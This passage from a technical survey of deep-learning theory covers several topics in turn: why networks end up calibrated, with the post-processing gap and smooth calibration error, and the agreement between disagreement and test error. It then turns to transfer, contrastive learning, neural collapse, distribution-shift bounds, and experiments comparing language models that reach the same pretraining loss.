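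Błasiok and colleagues prove a general rule behind the example. For any strictly proper loss, a predictor $f$ is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing function lowers its expected loss. A loss is strictly proper if the true probability is the only prediction that minimizes its expected value.

For the proof, take all the inputs on which $f$ outputs some value $v$. If $f$ is calibrated, the event occurs with probability $v$ in this group, so no other single prediction has a lower expected loss there. A post-processing function has to give the whole group the same value, so it can't lower the loss in any group. Now suppose that $f$ isn't calibrated, and let $\kappa(v)$ be the frequency of the event among inputs with output $v$. Replacing each $v$ with $\kappa(v)$ lowers the loss in every group where the two differ and leaves the other groups as they were.

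For example, suppose a predictor outputs 0.7 on a fifth of all inputs, and the event occurs on 60% of those. Its expected squared loss there is $0.6 \times 0.3^2 + 0.4 \times 0.7^2 = 0.25$. An output of 0.6 would give $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. Changing the output from 0.7 to 0.6 therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.01 on these inputs and by 0.002 averaged over all inputs.

The saving also measures how far the predictor is from calibration. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, show that for any proper loss and any number of classes, the calibration error is exactly the loss that the best relabelling removes. The rest is the refinement error, which depends on how well the outputs separate the classes. For squared loss with two classes, if $c(v)$ is the actual frequency among inputs with output $v$, the split is

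$$E[(y - f)^2] = \underbrace{E[(f - c(f))^2]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E[c(f)(1 - c(f))]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

The rule therefore requires only that relabelling can't help, which is much weaker than requiring the lowest possible loss.

Some models, such as decision trees, can relabel their own outputs. A tree sorts inputs into leaves and stores one prediction per leaf, so changing the stored numbers can produce any relabelling of its predictions. We should therefore expect a tree to be calibrated if training sets those numbers well. We can't expect deep networks to compute arbitrary jumps from one prediction to another, and nobody expects them to be perfectly calibrated, so we need an approximate version of the rule for them.

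### The post-processing gap and smooth calibration error

The approximate version allows only gentle corrections. A function $\eta$ is 1-Lipschitz if $\eta(u)$ and $\eta(v)$ never differ by more than $u$ and $v$ do. The post-processing gap is the most squared loss that a correction of this kind can save:

$$\text{pGap}(f) = E[(y - f(x))^2] - \inf_{\kappa} E[(y - \kappa(f(x)))^2]$$

where $\kappa(v) = v + \eta(v)$ for a 1-Lipschitz $\eta$, and $\kappa(v)$ must stay between 0 and 1. The theorem relates this gap to the smooth calibration error,

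$$\text{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta} E[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))]$$

where $\eta$ ranges over the 1-Lipschitz functions from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$. Here $\eta$ assigns a weight to each prediction. The expectation is large when the weights are positive where the event is more common than predicted and negative where it is less common. If $f$ is calibrated, the errors at each prediction average to zero, and no choice of weights gives a positive result.

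A small change in a predictor's outputs can make the expected calibration error (ECE) jump, but it changes the smooth error only slightly. Suppose the event always occurs on half of the inputs and never on the other half. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated. If its output changes to 0.51 on the first half and 0.49 on the second, the ECE, computed by grouping inputs by exact prediction, jumps from 0 to 0.49. The smooth error rises only to 0.0049, because the weights on 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02.

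For every predictor and every distribution,

$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \le \text{pGap}(f) \le 2\,\text{smCE}(f)$$

Both halves follow from expanding the squared loss after a correction $\eta$:

$$E[(y - f - \eta)^2] = E[(y-f)^2] - 2E[(y-f)\eta] + E[\eta^2]$$

The last term is never negative and the middle expectation is at most smCE, so no correction lowers the loss by more than 2 smCE. For the lower bound, let $\beta$ be the smooth error and $\eta$ be weights that attain it. Correcting each prediction by $\beta\eta$, and moving any result outside $[0,1]$ to the nearest endpoint, lowers the loss by at least $2\beta^2 - \beta^2 E[\eta^2]$. This is at least $\beta^2$ because $|\eta| \le 1$.

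The constants can't be improved. In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, the gap is 0.0097, just below the upper bound of twice the smooth error, 0.0098. For a fair coin with a forecast of 0.6, the smooth error is 0.1 and the gap equals the lower bound, $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The predictor that outputs 0.7 instead of 0.6 lies between these extremes. If it is calibrated elsewhere and has no other outputs within 0.1 of 0.7, its smooth error is $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$ and its gap is 0.002, while the theorem's bounds are 0.0004 and 0.04.

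Cross-entropy needs a different set of corrections. Suppose the event has probability 0.1 on half of the inputs and 0.9 on the rest. As a predictor's outputs on the two halves approach 0 and 1, its smooth calibration error stays near 0.05, but its cross-entropy grows without limit, and so does the reduction that a correction could achieve. Błasiok and colleagues therefore correct the logit $t = \ln(v/(1-v))$ instead of the probability $v$. Correcting the logit also suits neural networks, since engineers usually add layers before the final step that turns logits into probabilities. The corrections are 1-Lipschitz and at most 4 in absolute value. For instance, if none of them lowers the cross-entropy by more than 0.002, the smooth calibration error is at most about 0.03.

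The theorem covers yes-or-no labels. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends it to many classes and applies it to the meaning of language models' answers, with an explanation in its appendix.

### From the theorem to deep networks

Given the theorem, explaining why a network is calibrated means explaining why training leaves no easy reduction in loss of this kind. Błasiok and colleagues suggest three reasons. They prove one for an idealized training procedure, and the other two are heuristic.

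The proof concerns structural risk minimization, which picks from a family of predictors the one that minimizes

$$E[(y - f(x))^2] + \lambda\,\mu(f)$$

where $\mu(f)$ measures complexity, for example the depth of a network, and $\lambda$ sets the price of complexity. Suppose that post-processing a member of the family always gives another member, and that it raises $\mu$ by at most 1. The chosen predictor $f^*$ scores at least as well as any post-processed version of itself, whose penalty is at most $\lambda$ higher. Post-processing can therefore save at most $\lambda$ in squared loss, which means that $\text{pGap}(f^*) \le \lambda$ and $\text{smCE}(f^*) \le \sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the smooth error is at most 0.1. Applying this to real networks takes a further hypothesis, that stochastic gradient descent behaves as if it were penalizing some measure of complexity. Theorists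 have not established what that measure is.

One heuristic argument is that a few extra layers can compute any simple correction, so if an extra layer would noticeably lower the test loss of a leading network, its designers would probably have added one and retrained. This assumes that retraining would find the improvement. The other argument is that changing the weights so that the network computes $\kappa(f(x))$ instead of $f(x)$ may be an easy step for gradient descent, which would then have taken it by the end of training. The paper describes this conjecture as informal and speculative.

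All three arguments require a model that can compute the corrections. Deep networks can do this with a little added depth. Logistic regression can't, which explains the example with overlapping distributions.

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, replaced the idealized procedure with one that people use, which minimizes the average loss on a finite training set plus $\lambda$ times the squared norm of the predictor. If the family of predictors is closed under post-processing, the smooth calibration error on the training set is at most $\sqrt{\lambda + \varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the optimizer stops short of the minimum. The bound for new data adds a term for sampling error and six times the Rademacher complexity of the family. For networks that can fit random labels, that complexity is near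 its maximum, so the bound for new data is vacuous.

The closure assumption is also hard to satisfy. Fujisawa and Futami tested it on kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs. It holds for the common Laplace kernel when each input is a single number, but not when inputs have more dimensions, and it fails for the Gaussian kernel in any dimension. The paper proves a weaker bound that doesn't need closure, but for a kernel with values up to 1 and a million training examples, the bound guarantees only a smooth error below about 0.38, even with the best $\lambda$.

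### Test loss and memorization

The post-processing gap is an average over the whole distribution, so the theorem concerns the test loss. A network that memorizes a small dataset can have no gap on its training data but a large one on new data. Suppose a network for a two-class task always answers with confidence 0.99, and is right on every training example but on only 90% of new ones. On the training data, the only useful correction is to raise the confidence towards 1. On new data, lowering the confidence to 0.90 would reduce the cross-entropy from 0.47 to 0.33. Gradient descent doesn't make this correction, because it minimizes the training loss.

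Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why some generations of networks are better calibrated than others. Older image classifiers memorized small datasets, so a simple adjustment to their outputs could still reduce the test loss substantially. For newer models trained on very large datasets, the training and test losses are nearly equal, so if no simple adjustment would reduce the training loss, none would reduce the test loss by much.

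Berta and colleagues showed that a network can fail the condition even when its developers monitor the loss on held-out data. They trained two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, on three small datasets, ten times each. From each run they kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out validation images. They then applied one of the simplest possible corrections, temperature scaling, which multiplies all the logits by one number fitted to the validation images. This still lowered the test loss significantly.

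Calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different epochs. Once a network separates the training classes well, it can keep lowering the training loss by raising its confidence. It then becomes overconfident on new images, although its ability to tell the classes apart may still be improving. The epoch with the lowest validation loss is a compromise between the two errors. Berta and colleagues got a lower test loss by choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. At that epoch, the network is usually poorly calibrated before scaling, but its refinement error is lower.

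These results count against both heuristic arguments as general explanations. They don't refute the arguments for large language models, because the classifiers were trained for 300 epochs on small datasets, where training loss and test loss diverge. Berta and colleagues also found the conflict in a much simpler model, regularized logistic regression on two Gaussian classes, where calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different penalty strengths. Logistic regression can rescale its own logits, so if rescaling could still reduce the loss here, that is because of limited data and the penalty, not because the model family is too small.

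### Disagreement between trained networks

Calibration is also connected to test error. If two networks each get 10% of new inputs wrong, they could disagree on from 0% of inputs, if they make the same mistakes, to 20%, if they make mistakes on different inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result for networks trained on one dataset with different random seeds. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so it offers a way to estimate test error from unlabelled data.

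They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble of trained networks is calibrated. Imagine training the same architecture many times, and let $p_k(x)$ be the share of the resulting networks that answer $k$ on input $x$. The ensemble is calibrated for each class if, among the inputs on which a share $q$ of the networks answers $k$, a fraction $q$ really has label $k$. For two independently trained networks $h$ and $h'$,

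$$P(h(x) = y) = \sum_k E\bigl[p_k(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = k\}\bigr] = \sum_k E\bigl[p_k(x)^2\bigr] = P(h(x) = h'(x))$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y=k\}$ is 1 if the label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. The first equality holds because $h$ answers $k$ with probability $p_k(x)$. Calibration gives the second, since the label is $k$ on a fraction $q$ of the inputs where $p_k(x) = q$. The third holds because both networks answer $k$ with probability $p_k(x)^2$. Subtracting each end from 1 shows that the expected test error equals the expected disagreement rate. This is the generalization-disagreement equality.

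For example, take the pictures that 90% of the networks label "cat" and 10% label "dog". Two networks disagree on $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of them. If the ensemble is calibrated, 90% of these pictures show cats, which 10% of the networks get wrong, and 10% show dogs, which 90% get wrong. The average error is also 18%.

*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the same equality from the bias and variance of the ensemble. When calibration is only approximate, the difference between disagreement and test error is at most the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE), a relative of ECE that takes in the vote shares of all classes. Jiang and colleagues measured these quantities for sets of 100 ResNet-18 networks, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

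| What differs between networks | Test error | Disagreement | Difference | CACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| Training images | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.013 | 0.049 |
| Starting weights | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.030 | 0.098 |
| Order of the images | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.033 | 0.101 |

Networks that trained on the same images disagree about 10% less often than they err. Their calibration error is also about twice as high, which is consistent with the theorem, although the bound is three to four times larger than the actual difference between disagreement and error. The theorem doesn't explain why a single pair of networks gives a good estimate, because it concerns the average over many pairs, and an ensemble of only two networks has a CACE above 0.4.

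A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes calibration without explaining it. The arguments about post-processing don't explain it either, because no training run minimizes the loss of the ensemble's vote shares. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular in practice. Checking that the ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a preprint of the note.

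Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration can be assumed. They trained 25 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same classes. On both test sets, calibration got worse as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The bound is weakest where the networks disagree most, which is where an estimate of the error would be most useful. Yet the actual difference between disagreement and test error levelled off, so calibration error doesn't fully account for how closely the two rates agree.

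The equality also fails under some distribution shifts. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. Disagreement roughly matched test error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. If two networks trained on photographs make the same mistake on a sketch, the mistake adds to their test error but not to their disagreement.

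## Theory of representations, transfer and distribution shift

### Equal loss, different features

The theorems about test loss and calibration concern a network's outputs, but transfer also depends on its hidden layers. Suppose one hidden unit computes a feature $h$ and the next layer multiplies it by a weight $v$. If we multiply the unit's output by 0.01 and $v$ by 100, the product $vh$ stays the same, so the network computes the same function and has the same loss on any data.

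A linear probe may perform very differently on the two versions. When data are scarce, researchers usually train probes with a ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the probe's loss. A probe that needs a weight of 1 on the original feature needs a weight of 100 on the rescaled one, which raises the penalty from $\lambda$ to $10{,}000\lambda$. For example, suppose the label equals $h$, $h$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $\lambda = 0.01$. The best ridge probe then has a mean squared error of 0.0001 on the original feature and 0.98 on the rescaled one, close to the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

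An engineer can fix this by rescaling every feature to the same variance before training the probe, but rescaling can't recover a missing feature. Suppose two networks that tell cats from dogs are identical except for how they treat one hidden unit. In the first, the unit detects whether the photograph was taken indoors, but the next layer gives it a weight of zero. In the second, the unit always outputs zero. The two networks give identical outputs for every photograph, so they have the same training loss, test loss and calibration. If no other unit carries the information, a probe for "indoors" works on the first network but does no better than chance on the second. A guarantee of transfer therefore needs an assumption besides low loss, such as one about the architecture or how the two tasks are related.

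### Contrastive learning and the architecture

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The program makes two altered copies, or views, of each image by cropping it, changing its colours and so on. Training then makes the representations of two views of one image similar, and those of views of different images dissimilar. If $x$ and $x^+$ are views of the same image and $x_1^-, \dots, x_n^-$ are views of random images, a common loss is

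$$L(f) = E\left[-\log \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)} + \sum_{i} e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)}}\right]$$

Linear probes on such representations often classify images well. Early theories explained this by assuming that views of different dogs overlap, because close crops of two dogs can look alike, while views of a dog and a cat rarely do. Their guarantees depended on the views, the value of the contrastive loss and the number of features, but not on the architecture.

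Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, proved that guarantees of this kind can be vacuous. In their example, an input is a list of numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label depends only on the first $k$ of them. A view keeps those $k$ numbers and multiplies the rest by a random factor between 0 and 1. This changes only numbers that are irrelevant to the label, but it preserves their signs, so two different inputs never produce the same view.

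When views never coincide, anyone can build a useless representation with a low loss. Start from a good representation and give all views of an input the average of their vectors, which can't raise the loss. Then shuffle these vectors at random among the inputs. The loss only compares views of one input with views of random inputs, so if all inputs are equally probable, shuffling doesn't change it. But the vectors no longer have anything to do with the labels. With $N$ inputs and $d$ features, some shuffle leaves even the best linear probe with an error of at least

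$$\frac{1}{2} - O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d \log N}{N}}\right)$$

A guarantee that ignores the architecture must cover the shuffled representation too, so it can't promise much better than guessing for any representation with that loss. The researchers also trained networks on the example:

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Good one, built by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious one, built by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
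| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear map | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear map has the worst contrastive loss and the best accuracy of the three trained models. It can't compute signs, so it can't recover the original input and assign it an arbitrary vector. For a closely related loss and a label that equals the first number, Saunshi and colleagues proved that a linear representation's probe error is at most $32k$ times the gap between its loss and that of the best linear representation. The guarantee depends on the architecture because the comparison is with the best linear map rather than the best of all functions.

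Real images may be close to this situation. A ResNet-18 network identified which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images a new view came from with more than 99.5% accuracy. Adding a few pseudorandom pixels that identify each image removed any remaining overlap. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which have less built-in preference for local patterns, then reached a much lower contrastive loss than ResNet-18, but their probe accuracy fell close to chance. ResNet-18 was unaffected. The contrastive loss therefore can't be the full explanation. This kind of failure isn't typical of ordinary training, though, since the three architectures behaved much alike with the standard views and no added pixels.

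*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) responded with a theory that includes the architecture. In this theory, a model of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others. The theory therefore covers the realistic case, in which representations have far fewer features than the data have clusters.

### Next-word prediction and text classification

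Next-word prediction has a more direct link to some later tasks. To judge whether a film review is positive, one can append "This movie is" to it and compare the probabilities of "good" and "boring" as the next word. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) turns this idea into a theorem.

They call a two-class task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it with an expected classification loss of at most $\tau$, using no weight larger than $B$ in size. Let $\epsilon$ be the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value. Let $\gamma$ be the share of the pretraining text that looks like the task's text, so that $\gamma = 0.001$ if film reviews make up a thousandth of it. A linear classifier on the model's output probabilities can then achieve

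$$\text{classification loss} \le \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}$$

The proof replaces the true probabilities in the weighted sum with the model's. Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between two distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the squared change in the sum for any text is at most $2B^2$ times the excess cross-entropy on that text. Its average over all pretraining text is therefore at most $2B^2\epsilon$. In the worst case all the excess falls on the film reviews, so the average over reviews can be $1/\gamma$ times larger.

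The bound helps explain why prompts work. Without a prompt, the word after a review is probably something like "The". If the telling words share 1% of the probability, the classifier needs weights of about 100 to produce a score of 1. If a prompt raises their share to 50%, weights of 2 are enough. But the bound is very loose. With $B = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.001$, the second term is below 0.1 only if the model's cross-entropy is within about a millionth of a nat of the best possible. If the model's errors are spread evenly over all kinds of text, a refined version of the theorem replaces $\gamma$ with a number near 1, and a thousandth of a nat is enough. The theorem supports the claim that a lower loss helps with such tasks, but it can't be used to predict a real model's accuracy.

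A test of the idea used GPT-2 and a standard set of sentences from film reviews. A linear classifier that used the probabilities of at most 30 relevant words was right 82.6% of the time, and 85.4% with a prompt. A classifier on all 768 last-layer features reached 87.5% without a prompt, and fine-tuning reached 91.4%.

The rescaled-feature example doesn't contradict this theorem, because the theorem is about output probabilities, which the loss does constrain. Extending the theorem to the last hidden layer requires a further assumption, which implies that the features are linearly related to certain averages of the output word vectors. In GPT-2 this relation was only approximate, and the best linear fit left 18% to 39% of the squared length unexplained, depending on the dataset. The hidden features also classified better than those averages, and Saunshi, Malladi and Arora leave the reason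 as an open question.

### Features fixed up to a linear map

Under some conditions, the outputs do determine the last hidden layer almost completely. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) shows this for a large family of models, and the argument for softmax classifiers is short. Let $f(x)$ be the $d$ features that a network computes for input $x$, and $g(y)$ its output weights for class $y$, leaving out bias terms. If a second network with features $f'$ and output weights $g'$ gives the same probabilities, then for any classes $y$ and $y_0$

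$$(g(y) - g(y_0)) \cdot f(x) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = (g'(y) - g'(y_0)) \cdot f'(x)$$

Suppose the differences in output weights for some $d$ classes $y$ are linearly independent in both networks. The $d$ equations for these classes then have a unique solution, $f'(x) = A f(x)$, where the invertible matrix $A$ is the same for all inputs. A linear probe without a penalty can therefore do equally well on either network.

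The condition excludes the network with the unused "indoors" unit, because a weight of zero for every class makes the differences linearly dependent. But $A$ may still shrink a feature by a factor of 100, so the ridge probe's problem remains. The condition also requires more classes than features. ResNet-50 can't meet it, since it has 2,048 last-layer features and only 1,000 ImageNet classes, but GPT-2 can, with 768 features and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

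The same algebra can connect the features to hidden factors behind the data. Suppose $d$ such factors $z(x)$, such as an object's shape and position, determine the true label probabilities through a softmax of the same form. A network with the lowest possible cross-entropy outputs those true probabilities, so its features must be a linear transformation of $z(x)$. All results that recover hidden factors need an assumption of this sort about how the data arose, which is hard to test for photographs or text. They also apply only at an exact minimum, which no real training run reaches. In the experiments of *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, the features of separately trained models came closer to being linear transformations of each other as the models and datasets grew.

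### Diverse training tasks

Another way to avoid missing features is to train on several tasks that together need all of them. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, studied $t$ training tasks with $n$ examples each, followed by a new task with only $m$ examples. Every task applies its own simple function to one shared representation. The learner first fits the representation and the task functions together, then freezes the representation and fits only a new function. Up to constants and logarithms, its excess error on the new task is at most

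$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H}) + t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}$$

where $C(\mathcal{H})$ measures the complexity of the possible representations and $C(\mathcal{F})$ that of the task functions. With plenty of training data, only the last term matters. Suppose the representation reduces 1,000 input numbers to 10 features and the task functions are linear. The new task then needs roughly a hundredth of the examples that it would need if learned alone.

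The task diversity $\nu$ measures how well the training tasks cover the features that a new task might need. For linear task functions, it is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of $A^\top A/t$, where each row of $A$ holds one task's weights. With two features and two tasks, this eigenvalue is 0.5 if the tasks have weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so that each uses a different feature. If the weights are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.1)$, it is about 0.0025, and the first term of the bound is 200 times larger. If both tasks ignore the second feature, it is zero and the guarantee disappears, which is consistent with the "indoors" example.

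The assumptions are strong. All tasks must have the same input distribution, the learner must be able to express the true representation, and it must find the exact minimum of the training loss. The bound for deep networks also contains a product of the layers' weight norms, so it is probably vacuous for large networks.

### Neural collapse and few-shot learning

Engineers often pretrain on a single classification task with many classes rather than on many separate tasks. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers, covering three types of architecture and seven datasets, well past the point where the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. As training continued, the last hidden layer's features for all training images in a class contracted towards their average, the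 class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two means is about 96 degrees. The weights of the final layer lined up with the class means, and the network came to choose the class with the nearest mean. Papyan, Han and Donoho called this pattern neural collapse.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse explains few-shot learning, where a classifier must learn new classes from a handful of examples. For two classes with feature means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, they measure collapse by

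$$V = \frac{\text{Var}_1 + \text{Var}_2}{2\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}$$

which is small when each class forms a tight cluster far from the other. Their argument has three steps. If $V$ is small on the training images, it is also small on new images of the same classes, up to an error that shrinks as the number of images per class grows. If it is small on average over the training classes, it should also be small for new classes, up to an error that shrinks as the number of training classes grows. And if $V$ is small for the new classes, a few examples locate each class mean well enough to classify new images by the nearest mean.

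The second step treats classes as random examples, so it assumes that the new classes come from the same distribution as the training classes. It also requires every pair of possible classes to have clearly separate means. In the third step, the error for $k$ new classes with $n$ examples each is at most $16(k-1)V(1 + 1/n)$. With five classes, five examples each and $V = 0.01$, this bound is 77%, barely below the 80% error of guessing. A review, *Neural Collapse* (2022), also notes that the bound can be very large when the true error is small. If each class forms a round cloud of points in a space of 256 features, a stronger version of the bound gives 13%.

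The experiments support the second step within its assumptions. Galanti and colleagues varied the number of training classes from 5 to 60. With more classes, collapse was weaker on the training classes but stronger on new ones, and few-shot accuracy rose. Their best version reached about 75% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, using a linear classifier trained on five examples of each of five new classes. Still, $V$ was usually much larger on the new classes than on the training classes.

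Collapse can't explain transfer to tasks that depend on differences within a training class. If every cat photograph has exactly the same features, no probe can distinguish indoor cats from outdoor cats, or one breed from another. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports realistic experiments in which more collapse on the training set went with worse transfer. Other researchers have found that losses that separate the classes more can also transfer worse. In Hui et al.'s experiments, features collapsed on the training images but not on test images. Full collapse of test images onto the correct class means would be implausible anyway, because even a network trained on ten images would then have features sufficient to classify every new image as well as possible.

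The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Hui and colleagues count only complete collapse, after indefinite training on a fixed training set. Galanti's argument requires only a low $V$ on new data, and both papers found that more training data brings test features closer to collapse. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that tight clusters help a network recognize new classes of the same kind as those it trained on.

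### Distribution shift

For distribution shift, call the training distribution the source and the new one the target, and let $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on each. The standard bound, due to the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues, states that for every classifier $h$ in a class $H$

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + D + \lambda$$

The divergence $D$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $H$, between their rates of disagreement on the source and on the target. The best joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest value of $R_S(h^*) + R_T(h^*)$ for any single classifier $h^*$ in $H$. With a source error of 5%, a divergence of 10% and a joint error of 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

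The proof of the bound starts from the fact that $h$ can be wrong on a target input only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $D$ higher on the target than on the source. On the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these error and disagreement rates gives the bound.

One can estimate $D$ from unlabelled data, but $\lambda$ depends on the target labels, and no method can guarantee low target error without an assumption about them. Suppose that in the source photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, while in the target photographs every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. One rule labels each picture by the animal, and another labels grass "cow" and sand "camel". The rules agree on every source picture and disagree on every target picture.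 The training set and any unlabelled target pictures are the same whichever rule is correct. A network that gets 90% of the target pictures right under the first rule gets 10% right under the second, so any training method has a target error of at least 50% under one of the two rules.

Both rules can have zero source error, so the other terms of the bound must account for the failure. The rules agree everywhere on the source and disagree everywhere on the target, so $D = 1$ if $H$ contains both. A smaller class may have a smaller $D$, but then it can't fit both rules well. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the best joint errors under the two rules, then $D + \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 \ge 1$.

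This makes the bound nearly useless for large networks when the target data look unlike the source data. A class of networks that can fit random labels contains pairs that agree on photographs but disagree on sketches, which puts $D$ close to 1. The bound also doesn't explain the link Barak described between accuracy on the old and new ImageNet test sets.

### A solvable model of transfer

If some labelled target data are available, an engineer can retrain the last layer, and the distance between the distributions becomes a poor guide to whether transfer will succeed. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2024) shows this in a model that can be solved exactly, a deep linear network, which is a chain of matrix multiplications with no nonlinear steps. The source label is a weighted sum of $d$ random inputs plus noise, with weight vector $\beta_s$. The target label has a different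 weight vector $\beta_t$ of the same length, at an angle $\theta$ to $\beta_s$. The inputs have the same distribution in both tasks.

When pretraining starts from very small weights and has unlimited source data, the hidden layers keep only the direction $\beta_s$. They drop every other feature, because the source task doesn't need it. Retraining the last layer on $n$ target examples can then only rescale that one direction. If the weight vectors have length 1 and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

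$$\sin^2\theta + \frac{\sigma^2 + \sin^2\theta}{n - 2}$$

More data can't remove the first term, which is the part of the target that lies outside the retained direction. A network trained from scratch has no such floor, but it has to estimate all $d$ weights from the target data alone. The formulas give these approximate errors for $d = 500$ and $\sigma = 0.2$:

| Target examples | From scratch | Transfer, 30° | Transfer, 60° | Transfer, 90° |
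|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 490 | 1.98 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

An error of 1.00 is no better than always predicting zero. At 30 degrees, transfer helps with 250 examples and hurts with 1,000. At 60 degrees, it already hurts with 250. In the middle row, transfer beats training from scratch even at 90 degrees, where the source has nothing in common with the target, because the network trained from scratch is at the peak of double descent, where the number of examples nearly equals the number of inputs.

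In the same model, the distance between two tasks can be a poor guide to transfer. If the target weights are the exact opposite of the source weights, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tasks is 50 nats at this noise level, compared with 25 nats when the weights are at 90 degrees. Yet the opposite task transfers almost perfectly, because the last layer only needs to change the sign, while the task at 90 degrees doesn't transfer at all. Tahir and colleagues prove more generally that two tasks which need the same features can be arbitrarily far apart. They also report that fine-tuning all the weights helps when the features overlap enough, especially with little target data, and that nonlinear networks behaved qualitatively similarly in their simulations.

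Simon and colleagues, arguing in 2026 for a theory of deep learning, compare deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator in physics, a solvable case that builds intuition for harder ones. They want accurate predictions of average behaviour more than worst-case guarantees, and they accept that such a theory will fail in some small, handcrafted cases. By that standard, the shuffled representation in contrastive learning is not a serious objection, since ordinary training may never find it. The theory would have to predict which features a given architecture learns, for example that ResNet-18 ignores the identifying pixels and a vision transformer relies on them.

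## Experiments that match the loss and compare everything else

Most of the theory's counterexamples are hand-built networks. To test whether ordinary training also produces networks that match in loss but differ in other ways, researchers train several networks to the same or nearly the same performance on the original task, then compare them on something else. If the networks differ, the original loss can't explain why, so the cause must be the architecture, the training algorithm, the random seed or the length of training.

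### Language models at the lowest possible loss

Nobody knows the lowest possible cross-entropy on real text, so two language models with similar losses may still differ in how close they are to it. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, avoided this problem by generating text whose word probabilities they could compute exactly. They used three sources: a random grammar with 200 words and 50 types of phrase; a hidden Markov model, which chooses each word according to a hidden state; and a small version of Meta's language model OPT, restricted to its 2,000 most common tokens. Because they could generate unlimited text, the gap between training loss and test loss was negligible.

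Each model learned to predict a hidden word from the rest of its sentence. The lowest possible loss for the grammar is 3.196, and all models with more than about 9 million weights had nearly the same loss. The researchers then trained linear probes to identify the type of phrase that covers the first 8, 16 or 32 words of a sentence. The sentences used for probing came from the same distribution as the pretraining text, so there was no distribution shift.

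Among models with the same loss, the larger ones had better features. Increasing the size raised probe accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on the OPT text. With longer training, accuracy on the new tasks also kept rising after the pretraining loss had levelled off.

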